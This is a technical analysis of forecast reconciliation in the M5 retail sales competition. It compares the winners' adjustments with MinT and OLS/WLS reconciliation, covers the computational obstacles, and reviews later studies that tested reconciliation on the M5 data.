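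Anderer, who finished second, trained LightGBM models for each store using prices, events and the calendar as inputs, but not past sales. Anderer and Li report that leaving out past sales gave more stable forecasts for products that sell irregularly. But decision trees cannot continue a trend beyond the range of their training data, so if sales are rising across the chain, such a model can easily forecast too little for every product.

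Third, Anderer changed the loss function to correct errors of this kind. If e is actual sales minus the forecast, the penalty is

- e² when the forecast is too high
- λe² when the forecast is too low

With λ = 1, the loss is ordinary squared error. A larger λ penalizes low forecasts more, so the model learns to forecast higher, and a smaller λ has the opposite effect. Anderer trained the models with different values of λ, summed the product forecasts each time, and looked for the value that brought the sum closest to the N-BEATS forecast over the 28 days.

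A product that sells one unit on 40% of days and none on the others shows how this works. The forecast f that minimises the expected penalty is

f = 0.4λ / (0.6 + 0.4λ)

which is 0.400 when λ = 1, 0.388 when λ = 0.95 and 0.436 when λ = 1.16. For a product that sells exactly one unit every day, the best forecast is one whatever the value of λ. The multiplier therefore moves the forecasts of unpredictable products most. When λ is close to 1, the change is roughly (λ − 1)/2 times the product's mean absolute error.

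For the test period, λ = 0.95 gave the best match with the N-BEATS forecast, so the product forecasts had to come down slightly. To reduce the risk of relying on one value, Anderer averaged the forecasts from models with λ = 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99.

After the competition, Anderer and Li looked for the best multiplier for the earlier 28-day validation period. Actual sales were available, so they minimised the WRMSSE instead of the distance from the N-BEATS forecast, and got the lowest score, 0.529, at λ = 1.16. The two multipliers come from different criteria, but they suggest that the bias in the product forecasts changed direction from one month to the next. Keeping 1.16 for the test period would have raised the forecasts when the N-BEATS total implied lowering them.

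This is a reason to check product forecasts against the total every time, but it doesn't show how much the adjustment helped. Anderer and Li do not report the comparison needed to measure that, which is with the same models at λ = 1 in the test period. They describe the method as giving up some accuracy at the bottom of the hierarchy to gain more at the top. The entry did have unusually weak product forecasts, though leaving out past sales may explain more of that than a multiplier so close to 1.

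### Lahoud's rescaling to recent sales

Lahoud made a simpler adjustment. After forecasting every product, Lahoud multiplied the forecasts in each department of each store by a common factor so that the department's predicted average daily sales over the test period equaled its actual average over the previous 28 days.

Suppose the product forecasts for a food department add up to 1,100 units a day on average, but the department has recently sold 1,000. The method then multiplies each forecast by 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91, so a forecast of 2.2 units becomes 2. It needs 70 factors, one for each department. LightGBM still determines how the forecasts vary between products and between days.

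This is in effect middle-out forecasting. The method assumes that sales at the middle level, the department, will be the same over the next four weeks as over the last four, and it uses the product forecasts to divide them. Lahoud's LightGBM models were recursive, so fixing the department average probably prevented small errors from accumulating over the 28 days. But the method also cancels any overall rise or fall that the models correctly predict for a department, such as the effect of a holiday.

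### How the adjustments compare with MinT

Both entries reconciled forecasts in a loose sense, because they used information about an upper level to adjust the product forecasts until the two roughly agreed. Makridakis and colleagues relate the adjustments to earlier research on reconciling levels, but add that the value of these adjustments needs further study. Anderer and Li present their method as a variant of bottom-up and an alternative when optimal reconciliation is difficult.

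| | Upper-level information | What happens to the upper-level forecast | Use of past forecast errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderer | One forecast of total sales | Kept, as closely as one multiplier allows | None |
| Lahoud | 70 averages of recent sales | Kept exactly, on average over 28 days | None |
| MinT | Forecasts for all 12,350 aggregated series | Revised together with the product forecasts | Their variances and covariances set the weights |

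The important difference from MinT is that these methods adjust the store forecasts toward the chain's forecast, while MinT adjusts both. In the coffee example, the chain's forecast was 110 and the store forecasts added up to 100. Lahoud's method, applied with a target of 110, would give 66 and 44, the same as top-down with forecast proportions. Anderer's would also aim for a total of 110, but the more unpredictable store would take more of the increase. MinT gave a total of 103.6 because it also used the information about the total in the store forecasts.

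Anderer and Lahoud treated the upper-level figure as correct. If the N-BEATS forecast had been 5% too high, Anderer's procedure would have raised the product forecasts to match it, however accurate they were. The advantage was that neither entrant had to estimate a covariance matrix.

Januschowski and colleagues see corrections of this kind as a sign that something is missing from the model, but concede that such corrections have been surprisingly hard to beat in their own work at Amazon.

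### Where the winners gained accuracy

The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks scored 0.671. It forecast each product in each store by exponential smoothing and then added up the forecasts. Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat it, and only the five winners did so by more than 20%. The scores in the second row are averages over levels 2 to 9.

| Level | Best benchmark | In | Anderer | Jeon and Seong | Miyahara | Lahoud |
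|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, total sales | 0.426 | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.213 |
| 2 to 9, average | 0.591 | 0.409 | 0.407 | 0.431 | 0.425 | 0.422 |
| 10, product | 1.012 | 0.966 | 1.023 | 0.950 | 0.963 | 0.995 |
| 11, product in each state | 0.969 | 0.929 | 0.964 | 0.917 | 0.928 | 0.950 |
| 12, product in each store | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.875 | 0.886 | 0.897 |
| All levels | 0.671 | 0.520 | 0.528 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.536 |

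The winner's error was 53% lower than the benchmark's for total sales but only 3% lower for products in individual stores. The top 50 teams showed the same pattern, improving on the benchmark by an average of about 40% at the top level, 23% at levels 5 to 7, and 3% at the three lowest levels. About 94% of the winner's overall advantage came from the 154 series at levels 1 to 9.

The bottom-up forecasts improved much more at the top of the hierarchy than at the bottom. Most of the error in forecasting a single product's daily sales is random, and no model can remove it. These random errors largely cancel when thousands of products are added together, leaving the error that products share, for example from misjudging a weekend or a holiday. A global model that handles such days better will therefore improve the total much more than it improves each product forecast.

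Anderer's scores fit the method's emphasis on total sales. The entry was the best of the top 50 at levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, but ranked 48th or 49th at each of the three lowest levels, which cover individual products. At level 10 it was less accurate than the exponential smoothing benchmark. Lahoud's entry had the third-best score for total sales among the five winners but, like Anderer's, did worse at all three product levels than the entries by In, by Jeon and Seong, and by Miyahara.

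The order of the winners depends heavily on the WRMSSE. Makridakis and colleagues also ranked the methods on every series and averaged the ranks, which gave a slow-selling toy as much influence as total sales. This moved In down to 13th place and Anderer to 47th, behind the benchmark. Nearly all the series are at the three lowest levels, so this ranking mostly reflects the accuracy of product forecasts. A retailer that uses forecasts mainly to reorder stock might reasonably have preferred other entries.

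The results also come from a single period of four weeks. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) contrasts this with the next competition, which had twelve successive submission dates. Small differences in the M5 scores, such as those between third, fourth and fifth place, may therefore mean little. Teams even had difficulty choosing among their own forecasts. Of the 672 teams that had made a submission that would have beaten the best benchmark, 257 entered a different one.

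### The benchmarks by method of aggregation

The winners differed from the benchmarks in their models, data and loss functions, so their success does not isolate the effect of summing bottom-level forecasts. The benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because the organisers used some of the same models both bottom-up and top-down. For the top-down versions, they forecast total sales and split the forecast according to each series' share of sales in the last 28 days.

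| Base forecasts | Bottom-up | Top-down | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.682 |
| ARIMA | 0.908 | 0.796 | not tested |
| Average of both models | 0.723 | 0.745 | not tested |
| Exponential smoothing with events and benefit days | not tested | 0.679 | not tested |
| ARIMA with events and benefit days | not tested | 0.691 | not tested |

With exponential smoothing, bottom-up was better even for total sales, scoring 0.426 against 0.470 for forecasting the total directly. With ARIMA, top-down was better for the total, scoring 0.615 against 0.829 for bottom-up. This is likely because the automatic ARIMA procedure missed weekly patterns in many of the sparse product series, while those patterns are clear in the total.

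The choice of model mattered more than the direction. With bottom-up, simple exponential smoothing, which has no seasonal pattern, scored 0.969, while the version that could include a seasonal pattern scored 0.671. Using a global model did not guarantee a good score. The organisers' global random forest, another method based on decision trees, scored 1.065 with bottom-up, worse than any method in the table. It was trained on short stretches of recent sales, without prices or events.

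Adding events and benefit days to top-down exponential smoothing improved its score from 0.720 to 0.679, or about 6%. At the top level the improvement was over 25%. Part of the winners' advantage over the best benchmark therefore probably came from information the benchmark did not use.

Of the benchmarks, the average of the bottom-up and top-down forecasts came closest to optimal combination. It weights the two methods equally, regardless of their past errors. In the coffee example, averaging bottom-up with top-down using forecast proportions would give 105, 63 and 42. Makridakis and colleagues' statement that the average outperformed both of its components is true only of the average ranks, because its WRMSSE of 0.682 was slightly worse than the 0.671 for bottom-up.

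The two measures disagree because the average was better than bottom-up at levels 10 to 12 and worse at all nine levels above. For products in individual stores, the bottom-up and top-down forecasts both scored 0.915, and their average scored 0.905. For total sales, the average scored 0.444, between bottom-up and top-down. Even this crude combination slightly improved the product forecasts, but it moved the totals towards the weaker top-down forecast. None of the benchmarks used OLS, WLS or MinT, which might have chosen better weights.

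### Combining the best entries

No team was best at every level. Among the top 50, the team Daniela A, which placed 28th overall, had the best forecast of total sales, with a score of 0.162. Anderer led at four of the next five levels, while In led at the store level and at levels 7 to 9. Jeon and Seong were best at levels 10 and 11, and wyzJack, a student team that placed sixth, was best at level 12.

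Makridakis and colleagues calculated that taking the best entry at each level would give a score of 0.508, 2.3% better than the winner's. These forecasts come from five different teams, and the lower-level forecasts do not sum to the higher-level ones, so a retailer would have to reconcile them before using them together. The organisers took the result as evidence that better reconciliation methods could bring substantial gains.

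They also tried a plain average of the five entries, which adds up automatically because each entry does. It scored 0.510, almost as good as choosing the best entry at each level and 2.0% better than the winner. It beat the winner at all twelve levels and the best individual entry at six. Its largest loss was for total sales, where it scored 0.181 compared with 0.162 for Daniela A.

On these figures, a method that only preserved the best forecasts at each level would have gained less than half a percent over simple averaging. Reconciliation could gain more, since optimal weights can improve forecasts at every level. Both calculations also rely on hindsight, because the organisers picked the five entries after seeing the test results. A team in June 2020 would have had to identify them from past data, when many teams failed to pick the best of their own submissions.

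## Why optimal reconciliation was missing from the winning entries

None of the five M5 winners used optimal combination or MinT, and neither did any of the organisers' 24 benchmarks. Eighteen of the benchmarks were bottom-up, five were top-down and one averaged the two. The organisers, Makridakis and colleagues, chose them for their popularity, availability, ease of use and low computing requirements, criteria that probably counted against MinT.

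Less is certain about the other entries. Of the 12 other leading entries whose methods are known, four, unlike the winner, used LightGBM alongside other kinds of model, and the organisers' summaries of these four mention no reconciliation. One of the four came from MonashSL, a student team whose name suggests a link to Hyndman's university. The methods of the remaining 33 teams are unknown and can't be inferred from their forecasts, because bottom-up and reconciled forecasts both add up across the hierarchy.

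Five winning entries are also a small sample. If one team in ten had used reconciliation, and it had made no difference to their chances, the probability that none of the five winners used it would still be about 59%. Its absence is therefore weak evidence about the method's accuracy.

### Attempts that failed

Makridakis and colleagues, citing the 2011 paper on optimal combination, report that many teams tried to apply well-known reconciliation methods but failed. They suggest the reasons were "probably" the size of the dataset, the complexity of the hierarchy, the need for non-negative forecasts and the extra computing cost. They do not name or count the teams, and it is unclear whether the methods failed to run or ran but gave poor forecasts. As organisers, they could draw on emails from some of the leading teams and on the roughly 600 discussion topics and 650 code notebooks that entrants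 posted on Kaggle. Their report is good evidence that teams tried reconciliation, but the reasons they give for the failures are their own inference.

Anderer is the only winner known to have tried MinT. Anderer and Li write that it was difficult to obtain an optimal reconciliation with MinT in experiments during the competition. They do not say which version of the error covariance matrix W Anderer used, or whether the obstacle was memory, time or accuracy. They say that Anderer had no time to compare N-BEATS with other models for total sales, and that computing resources on Kaggle were limited. These limits may also have cut short the work on MinT.

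### Memory and computing time

The most direct way to program the 2011 method needs more memory than most personal computers had in 2020. It calculates the bottom-level forecasts as (S′S)⁻¹S′ŷ, so it stores the summing matrix S, which has 42,840 rows and 30,490 columns, and multiplies it out to get S′S. Every pair of bottom-level series shares at least the grand total, so S′S contains no zeros. The final matrix of weights, (S′S)⁻¹S′, is as large as S.

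| Matrix | Rows × columns | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| S, every entry stored | 42,840 × 30,490 | 9.7 GiB |
| S, only the ones stored | 42,840 × 30,490 | about 4 MiB |
| S′S | 30,490 × 30,490 | 6.9 GiB |
| Full W | 42,840 × 42,840 | 13.7 GiB |
| Diagonal W, only the variances stored | 42,840 × 42,840 | 0.3 MiB |
| Covariances of the gaps, U′WU | 12,350 × 12,350 | 1.1 GiB |

Most of that memory is unnecessary. Each bottom-level series counts once at each of the twelve levels, so only 365,880 of the 1.3 billion entries in S are ones, and sparse-matrix software stores only those. The version of the formula that works from the gaps between levels replaces S′S with the smaller matrix in the last row. The work of inverting a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its size, so inverting the smaller one takes about one fifteenth as many calculations. With OLS or WLS, the whole problem would have fitted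 on an ordinary laptop.

Entrants could have used existing algorithms and software. The fast algorithms of Hyndman, Lee and Wang dated from 2014, and the journal version of their paper, published in 2016, is listed in OTexts' *Further reading*. In their guide to the *hts* package, Hyndman and colleagues describe a single setting that switches from OLS to either form of WLS. Users can supply base forecasts from any source. They can also describe crossed groups with a table of labels, so the complexity of the M5 hierarchy was not a serious obstacle. One practical difficulty may have been that *hts* runs in R, while tools such as the N-BEATS software Anderer used run in Python.

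MinT with a full covariance matrix was harder to use because entrants first received only 1,913 days of sales, too few for the sample covariance matrix, with its 918 million distinct entries, to have an inverse. Using the smaller covariance matrix of the gaps between each aggregate forecast and the sum of its bottom-level forecasts doesn't help, because there are 12,350 gaps, still far more than the number of days.

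Shrinkage towards the variances makes the matrix invertible and doesn't require the computer to hold W in memory. The past errors, one for each series and day, take up 0.6 GiB, and a program can calculate the covariances of the gaps directly from them. But an entrant would probably have had to write that program and decide what to do about products that went on sale partway through the period.

The estimates would also have been noisy. Over 1,913 days, the estimated correlation between two unrelated series typically differs from zero by about 0.02. That error is small for one pair, but there are so many pairs that about 46 million of them would have estimated correlations above 0.045 or below -0.045 by chance.

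*The Nixtlaverse* reports measurements from 2026 for all 42,840 series, on a machine with 48 GiB of memory. Its authors work for Nixtla, which makes the software they tested. Building the twelve-level hierarchy took 258 seconds and up to 28.5 GiB of memory. The operating system then stopped two runs that stored every entry of the matrices, one for MinT with shrinkage and one for bottom-up. Bottom-up only adds forecasts together, so the problem in that run was how the software stored the sums.

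The sparse version of MinT, using only the variances, took 179 seconds for one set of base forecasts and 197 for another. Nixtla explains in its documentation that this version never builds the full matrix of weights and instead approximates the solution iteratively. It recommends the sparse methods for hierarchies with thousands of bottom-level series. Memory use still peaked at 43.6 GiB, and the first attempt failed because the program held the data for both sets of forecasts at once. Much of this memory was taken up by the sales data and a table of 66 million fitted values, although the method needs only one variance per series.

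These results make the reported failures easy to believe, since a team could have chosen a feasible method and still run out of memory because of how its software handled the data. But the results also show that the M5 was not too large for reconciliation, at least in the versions that ignore covariances.

Petropoulos, Hollyman and Spiliotis (2025) still maintain, in *Scalable forecast reconciliation through (un)guided sub-hierarchies*, that existing methods struggle with large hierarchies because of the computation they require. Spiliotis was one of the M5 organisers. They propose splitting the hierarchy into smaller ones, chosen at random or by grouping similar series, and reconciling each separately. Splitting would make full covariance matrices more manageable, but OLS and WLS don't need it at the size of the M5. *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) describes solving a problem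 with about 4.19 billion forecasts on high-memory cloud machines. The problem had nearly 100,000 times as many forecasts as the M5, but only about four times as many constraints.

### Forecasts below zero

Reconciliation can turn a small positive forecast into a negative one, which makes no sense for sales. *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (Di Fonzo and Girolimetto, 2021) explains how this happens. If the product forecasts add up to more than the forecast of the total, reconciliation lowers each product forecast by a share of the difference. When that share is larger than the forecast, the result is negative, so a forecast of zero becomes negative if it takes any share of the reduction. Traditional top-down methods avoid this because splitting a positive total by positive shares gives only positive forecasts.

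Suppose a slow-selling tea has base forecasts of 0.2 units in store A, 4 in store B and 3 for the two together. The store forecasts add up to 1.2 units more than the total forecast. OLS divides the difference equally, raising the total forecast and lowering each store forecast by 0.4, so the forecast for store A becomes −0.2.

| Method | Total | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 3 | 0.2 | 4 |
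| OLS | 3.4 | −0.2 | 3.6 |
| OLS, negative forecast set to zero, then summed | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| OLS with a non-negativity constraint | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| WLS, error variance proportional to sales | 3.6 | 0.17 | 3.43 |

The simplest fix is to set negative forecasts to zero and add up the stores again. This can only raise forecasts, so over thousands of products it can push the totals too high. Wickramasuriya, Berwin Turlach and Hyndman published a more careful solution, non-negative reconciliation, in 2020, the year of the M5. It still finds the coherent forecasts closest to the base forecasts, but only among those with no bottom-level forecast below zero. In the example, the method sets store A's forecast to zero and divides the remaining gap of 1 between store B and the total.

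Actual sales are never negative, so replacing the ordinary OLS forecasts with the nearest non-negative ones cannot increase the summed squared error. But the non-negativity constraint may make the method biased, and it takes more computing. Ordinary reconciliation uses the same weights every day. With the constraint, the products that end up at zero depend on that day's forecasts, so the program has to solve a separate problem for each of the 28 days, keeping 30,490 forecasts from falling below zero each time.

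The weights matter more than the constraint in this example. If the error variance of each forecast is proportional to expected sales, WLS lowers both store forecasts by about 14%, and neither gets near zero. Slow-selling products usually have small error variances, so variance scaling should produce far fewer negative forecasts than OLS, but it can still produce some, especially when gaps at several levels affect a product. The organisers cite the 2011 paper, which proposed OLS, so the teams they had in mind may have used the version most prone to this problem.

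Negative forecasts would also have done little damage to a team's score. The WRMSSE treats them like any other forecast, and a team could set them to zero before submitting without making its entry incoherent, because the organisers calculated all the totals from the product forecasts. *The Nixtlaverse* provides an indirect test using unreconciled base forecasts. Between 11.7% and 16.7% of one neural network's forecasts were negative, yet setting them to zero improved its WRMSSE only from 1.888 to 1.885. The same change improved the score for exponential smoothing from 0.673 to 0.670. Reconciliation could produce larger negative values, but on this evidence the need for non-negative forecasts is one of the weaker explanations.

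### What the contest rewarded

Because M5 entrants submitted forecasts for only the bottom level, their forecasts added up automatically. Reconciliation was therefore worth their time only if it improved accuracy.

Greater accuracy would have been valuable, since a score 2% lower would have brought the tenth-placed team level with fifth place, the last of the main prizes. The format also gave teams reason to use forecasts made at the upper levels, because those levels accounted for most of the score. Anderer and Li adjusted their product forecasts to total sales partly because of this weighting and partly because using several levels would have taken much more computing. A single multiplier let teams use information from the upper levels with less computing than MinT.

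MinT would have required base forecasts for 12,350 more series. Simple ones are quick to make. In the 2026 tests, fitting exponential smoothing models to all 30,490 bottom-level series took less than 12 minutes on 20 processors. But simple forecasts of the upper levels were much worse than the totals the winners got by adding up product forecasts. The organisers' best direct forecast of total sales, exponential smoothing with events and benefit days, had an error of 0.350, compared with 0.199 for the winner's summed forecasts.

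A less accurate forecast can improve a better one if the two make different mistakes. If the errors of these two were unrelated and averaged zero, the best combination would put 24% of the weight on the direct forecast and reduce the error from 0.199 to 0.173. The benefit shrinks as the errors become more correlated and disappears at a correlation of about 0.57. Both would miss the same unexpected rise or fall in sales, so a correlation that high is quite possible. Even with unrelated errors, the improvement at the top level alone would lower the overall score by only about 0.002. To gain much from reconciliation, a team needed strong forecasts at many of the upper levels, which meant building a second set of models as carefully as the first.

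Setting the reconciliation weights would also have required past errors for every series, which forecasting programs do not always supply. *The Nixtlaverse* has no MinT results for one outside program because that program did not provide fitted values for past sales. M5 teams could have used errors from their validation tests instead, since most of the leading teams whose methods are known tested their models on at least the last four 28-day periods. Those 112 days of errors would have been enough to estimate variances for WLS, though far too few for the covariances. But a team would have had to run its upper-level models on the same periods and then check whether reconciliation improved the forecasts. Many teams already had trouble identifying the best of their submissions, so another set of choices carried some risk.

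### Shared code and global models

Many entrants may never have considered reconciliation. Makridakis and colleagues describe LightGBM as the standard choice in recent Kaggle forecasting contests, and the winners of earlier contests on grocery sales and restaurant visits had used it. Entrants also shared code. Like the winner, Anderer built on a public notebook, taking the initial LightGBM inputs and settings from one by Konstantin Yakovlev. A team that started from code for forecasting products in stores could submit its output directly. Adding MinT meant going beyond the shared code and learning a method from a different research field. That many entrants never considered reconciliation is an inference from how the leading teams worked, but it requires fewer assumptions than supposing that thousands of teams tested it and rejected it.

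The global models may also have left less for reconciliation to correct. If reconciliation helps mainly by pooling information, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, these models had already pooled some of it. Adding up their forecasts carries shared patterns, such as the effect of a holiday, to the upper levels without a separate model for those levels.

But a global model that learns from many series doesn't necessarily use all their latest sales in each forecast. If a new competitor opens nearby and sales across a store fall by 5%, the drop is clear in the store's total within a few weeks, but hard to see in a product that sells one unit every three days. A global model whose only inputs are each product's own recent sales, prices and the calendar can miss the drop in every product and forecast too much for the whole store. Comparing the sum of its forecasts with a direct forecast of the store's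 sales would reveal the error.

The second- and fifth-placed entries both corrected for errors of this kind. Makridakis and colleagues think the adjustments may have reduced bias and helped the models follow long-term trends that are easier to see at higher levels. If they are right, even some of the best global models in the contest made errors that upper-level forecasts could reduce.

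## Optimal reconciliation tested on the M5 data, 2021 to 2026

The M5 data are public, so anyone can make forecasts for the upper levels and run the comparison the winners did not run. Ma and Fildes did this in 2021, and at least three studies from 2026 bear on the same question. In several of these tests, the forecasts being reconciled were much weaker than the winners', and the results depend heavily on how weak they were.

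### Bottom-up LightGBM in other months

Ma and Fildes first asked whether the winning approach would have worked as well at another time. They scored five models on five consecutive 28-day periods, ending with the official test period. Two were LightGBM models, one recursive and one direct, trained on all 30,490 product series with the winner's input features. Ma and Fildes added up these models' product forecasts to get forecasts for the higher levels. They trained a third LightGBM model, which was middle-out, on the 70 store-department series and split its forecasts among products according to their sales in the previous four weeks. The last two models used lasso regression, a local method that drops weak predictors, one with bottom-up and the other with optimal reconciliation.

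The table gives the WRMSSE over all twelve levels.

| Test period in 2016 | LightGBM bottom-up, recursive | LightGBM bottom-up, direct | LightGBM middle-out | Lasso bottom-up | Lasso reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–28 February | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.534 | 0.852 | 1.032 |
| 29 February–27 March | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.631 | 0.706 | 0.779 |
| 28 March–24 April | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.509 | 0.592 | 0.594 |
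| 25 April–22 May (public leaderboard) | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.576 | 0.661 | 0.777 |
| 23 May–19 June (official test) | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.669 | 0.881 |
| Average | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.563 | 0.696 | 0.813 |

The two bottom-up LightGBM models almost swapped places between the public leaderboard period and the official one. Their scores for individual products were steady, and the recursive model scored between 0.814 and 0.867 in every period. The instability came from the upper levels. For total sales, the recursive model's error rose from 0.213 to 0.537 between those two periods, while the direct model's fell from 0.565 to 0.188. Middle-out was never the worst of the three LightGBM models and was the best on average.

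The winning entry was less erratic because it averaged both types of model. When Ma and Fildes reran its code, it scored 0.518 in the official period and 0.634 in the one before, and averaged 0.584 over all five. Middle-out beat it in four of the five, once by only 0.001. Miyahara, who finished fourth with direct LightGBM models, had seen scores as poor as 0.656 in earlier periods and did not expect to place so high. Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery". The official result therefore makes summed product forecasts look more reliable for totals than they were in most of the preceding months, and understates how much a good upper-level forecast might have added.

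They explain the unstable totals with the formula for the error variance of a bottom-up total. If eᵢ is actual sales minus the forecast for product series i, it is

Σᵢ Var(eᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Training a model on product series reduces the first sum but does not account for the second. The second sum covers about 465 million pairs, so even tiny covariances matter. If all the errors had the same variance and an average correlation of just 0.001, the total's error variance would be about 31 times as large as with uncorrelated errors. Bias also accumulates, although the formula does not include it. If every product forecast is 0.01 units too low, the forecast for the chain is 305 units too low.

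Ma and Fildes then measured the correlations. Of the three LightGBM models, the recursive model had the least correlated errors in the public leaderboard period, when its totals were excellent. In the official period, its errors were the most correlated at the highest levels. Over all five periods, middle-out had the lowest correlations. This fits their explanation, but because the errors for individual products were steady, the formula already implies that only covariance and bias could explain the unstable totals. They do not establish why the errors moved together in some months and not in others, though they mention extreme weather affecting a whole store or region as one possibility.

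### Reconciling simple forecasts

Ma and Fildes used lasso regressions for both bottom-up and reconciliation, so the two can be compared directly. For bottom-up, they fitted a regression to each product in each store. For reconciliation, they fitted one to each of the 42,840 series and adjusted the forecasts so that they added up. The predictors were price, day of the week, month and calendar events, but not past sales. The price for an aggregate series was the average across its products.

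Reconciliation scored worse in all five periods. The difference was large in the official period (0.881 against 0.669) and negligible in the period with the closest scores (0.594 against 0.592).

| Level | Lasso bottom-up | Lasso reconciled |
|---|---|---|
| 1, total sales | 0.499 | 0.487 |
| 9, each department in each store | 0.746 | 1.102 |
| 12, each product in each store | 0.928 | 0.954 |
| All twelve levels | 0.696 | 0.813 |

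For total sales, reconciliation was better in three of the five periods, but for departments in each store it was worse in all five. Its score for those departments in the official period was 1.405, meaning its errors were larger than the usual day-to-day change in sales.

Ma and Fildes don't name the weights they used, but they cite the 2011 paper, which proposed OLS, for their method. Their scores also suggest OLS. When they reconciled middle-out forecasts for levels 1 to 9 with LightGBM product forecasts for levels 10 to 12, the scores for the total and for departments in each store stayed the same to three decimal places in every period. OLS would produce this result because a department in one store has about 436 product series on average. It closes almost the entire gap between the department's forecast and the sum of its product forecasts by changing the product forecasts, and moves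 the department's forecast by less than 1% of the gap. Structural scaling would have moved the total a quarter of the way towards the sum of the product forecasts, because three of the twelve levels came from the product model. Variance scaling would normally have moved the total visibly too.

Weak forecasts for departments may explain the loss. A regression for a single product uses that product's price, while a regression for a department uses only an average price, which barely changes when one item's price is cut. But Ma and Fildes do not report scores for the forecasts before reconciliation, so nobody can check this from their results.

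OLS itself could also have made the forecasts less accurate, because it ignores the size of a series. An extra 10 units a day is trivial for a department that sells 2,000 but is 25% of sales for one that sells 40. Methods that weight by error variance are meant to avoid this problem, but the lasso test provides no evidence about them.

*The Nixtlaverse*, written by employees of the company that makes the software, tests variance scaling on all 42,840 series. They made one set of base forecasts with exponential smoothing and another with LightGBM, then compared bottom-up with the sparse version of MinT that uses only variances. The table shows the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) over a single 28-day period.

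| Forecasts | Exponential smoothing, mean of all series | Exponential smoothing, total sales | LightGBM, mean of all series | LightGBM, total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.031 | 0.653 | 1.476 | 2.163 |
| Bottom-up | 1.029 | 0.677 | 1.653 | 1.723 |
| MinT, variances only | 1.033 | 0.672 | 1.321 | 0.605 |

Reconciliation made almost no difference to the exponential smoothing forecasts, which already nearly agreed. Their largest gap was 1,051 units, compared with 18,071 for LightGBM. For total sales, the direct forecast was slightly better than either alternative.

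With LightGBM, MinT cut the error for total sales by 72% and improved the forecasts at every level that the paper reports. Bottom-up also improved the total, but it raised the error for departments from 1.149 to 5.694. The total can be much more accurate than the departments when department forecasts that are too high offset others that are too low. MinT combines forecasts from all twelve levels, so a similar cancellation may explain why its total was so much better than both the direct and bottom-up forecasts. With only one test period, some of that cancellation may have been luck.

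This LightGBM model was much weaker than the winners' models. It was untuned, and its inputs were the day of the week, the month and sales 7, 14 and 28 days earlier, with no prices or events. Bottom-level forecasts from a model with the same settings, summed up the hierarchy, had a WRMSSE of 1.045, about twice the winner's 0.520 and worse than the 0.847 from repeating the previous week's sales. The result shows that variance scaling can greatly improve a set of hierarchical forecasts when some of them are very poor. A team whose forecasts were already good would have had less to gain from it.

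The mean MASE also barely reflects levels 1 to 9, which make up most of the M5 score but contain only 0.4% of the series. In another test in *The Nixtlaverse*, a neural network had the lowest mean MASE of five methods (0.874) but the highest WRMSSE (1.888), because its forecasts added up to only 70% of actual sales. The paper gives no WRMSSE for the reconciled forecasts, so it is unclear whether the small changes with exponential smoothing would have raised or lowered an M5 score.

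Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) ran a third test of reconciliation on simple forecasts in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*. They compared several kinds of model on nine data sets from four retailers, including the M5, and used reconciled exponential smoothing as a benchmark. They tried bottom-up, top-down, OLS, both forms of WLS and, for the one hierarchy small enough, MinT with shrinkage. On the M5, over four 28-day periods between November 2015 and February 2016, the best of these scored 0.945, while their tuned LightGBM model, with forecasts simply added up from the bottom level, scored 0.697.

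In that benchmark, the exponential smoothing models for products in each store had no seasonal pattern, so they could not allow for busier weekends. The same restriction had made the organisers' exponential smoothing benchmark much less accurate. These product models also ignored prices and promotions, which LightGBM used. Most of the difference between 0.945 and 0.697 probably comes from the forecasting models, so it is weak evidence about reconciliation.

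### Reconciling forecasts close to the winners' standard

The most relevant result in Ma and Fildes comes from their second test, which combined middle-out forecasts for the upper nine levels with LightGBM product forecasts for the lower three. With the recursive product model, the reconciled forecasts had an average error of 0.556 over the five periods, compared with 0.563 for middle-out alone and 0.612 for adding up the same product forecasts (bottom-up). The reconciled forecasts beat middle-out in every period, by 0.4% to 1.8%, and beat bottom-up in all but the public leaderboard period, when the recursive model's totals were unusually accurate.

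The gain over bottom-up came entirely from the upper levels. Reconciliation changed the recursive model's scores for products in each store by at most 0.005, and made them worse in three periods. The results were less favourable with the direct product model, and the reconciled forecasts did no better than middle-out on average.

Ma and Fildes also reconciled an average of the recursive and direct product forecasts, which resembles the winning entry. This scored 0.560 in the official period, well behind the 0.518 they got from the winner's code, so a team using this method would probably have missed the prizes in June 2016. But it beat the winner's code in each of the other four periods, and its average was 0.557 against 0.584.

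This is good evidence that a strong model for departments can improve the totals from a strong model for products, but weaker evidence for optimal weights. OLS kept the upper forecasts almost unchanged, as a top-down method would, and used the product forecasts to divide them. A simpler method, scaling each department's product forecasts to match the department forecast, would use the same information, but Ma and Fildes did not test it. They also report middle-out results for only one starting level, though they note that the method's success depends on choosing the right level.

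Iyer and Dabbeeru tested models of similar quality but got a different result. They tuned LightGBM and a "world model", a neural network that keeps a running summary of each product and updates it for planned prices and promotions. Both forecast products in each store. Over the last 84 days of their M5 data, LightGBM averaged 0.618, the world model 0.595 and the average of their forecasts 0.587. The winner's code averaged 0.595 in the three matching periods tested by Ma and Fildes. (Iyer and Dabbeeru describe the last 28 of these days as the competition's evaluation period, but their data end in May 2016, before it began.)

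They then used weighted least squares to combine each model's product forecasts with exponential smoothing forecasts for all the levels above. The table compares LightGBM with other methods on earlier test periods. Favorita is a grocery chain in Ecuador, Breakfast at the Frat covers breakfast products in 77 stores, and the other six data sets are product categories from Dominick's, a former Chicago supermarket chain. Each figure is a WRMSSE averaged over levels.

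| Data set | LightGBM, summed | LightGBM reconciled with exponential smoothing | Best reconciled exponential smoothing | Average of LightGBM and world model, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.945 | 0.658 |
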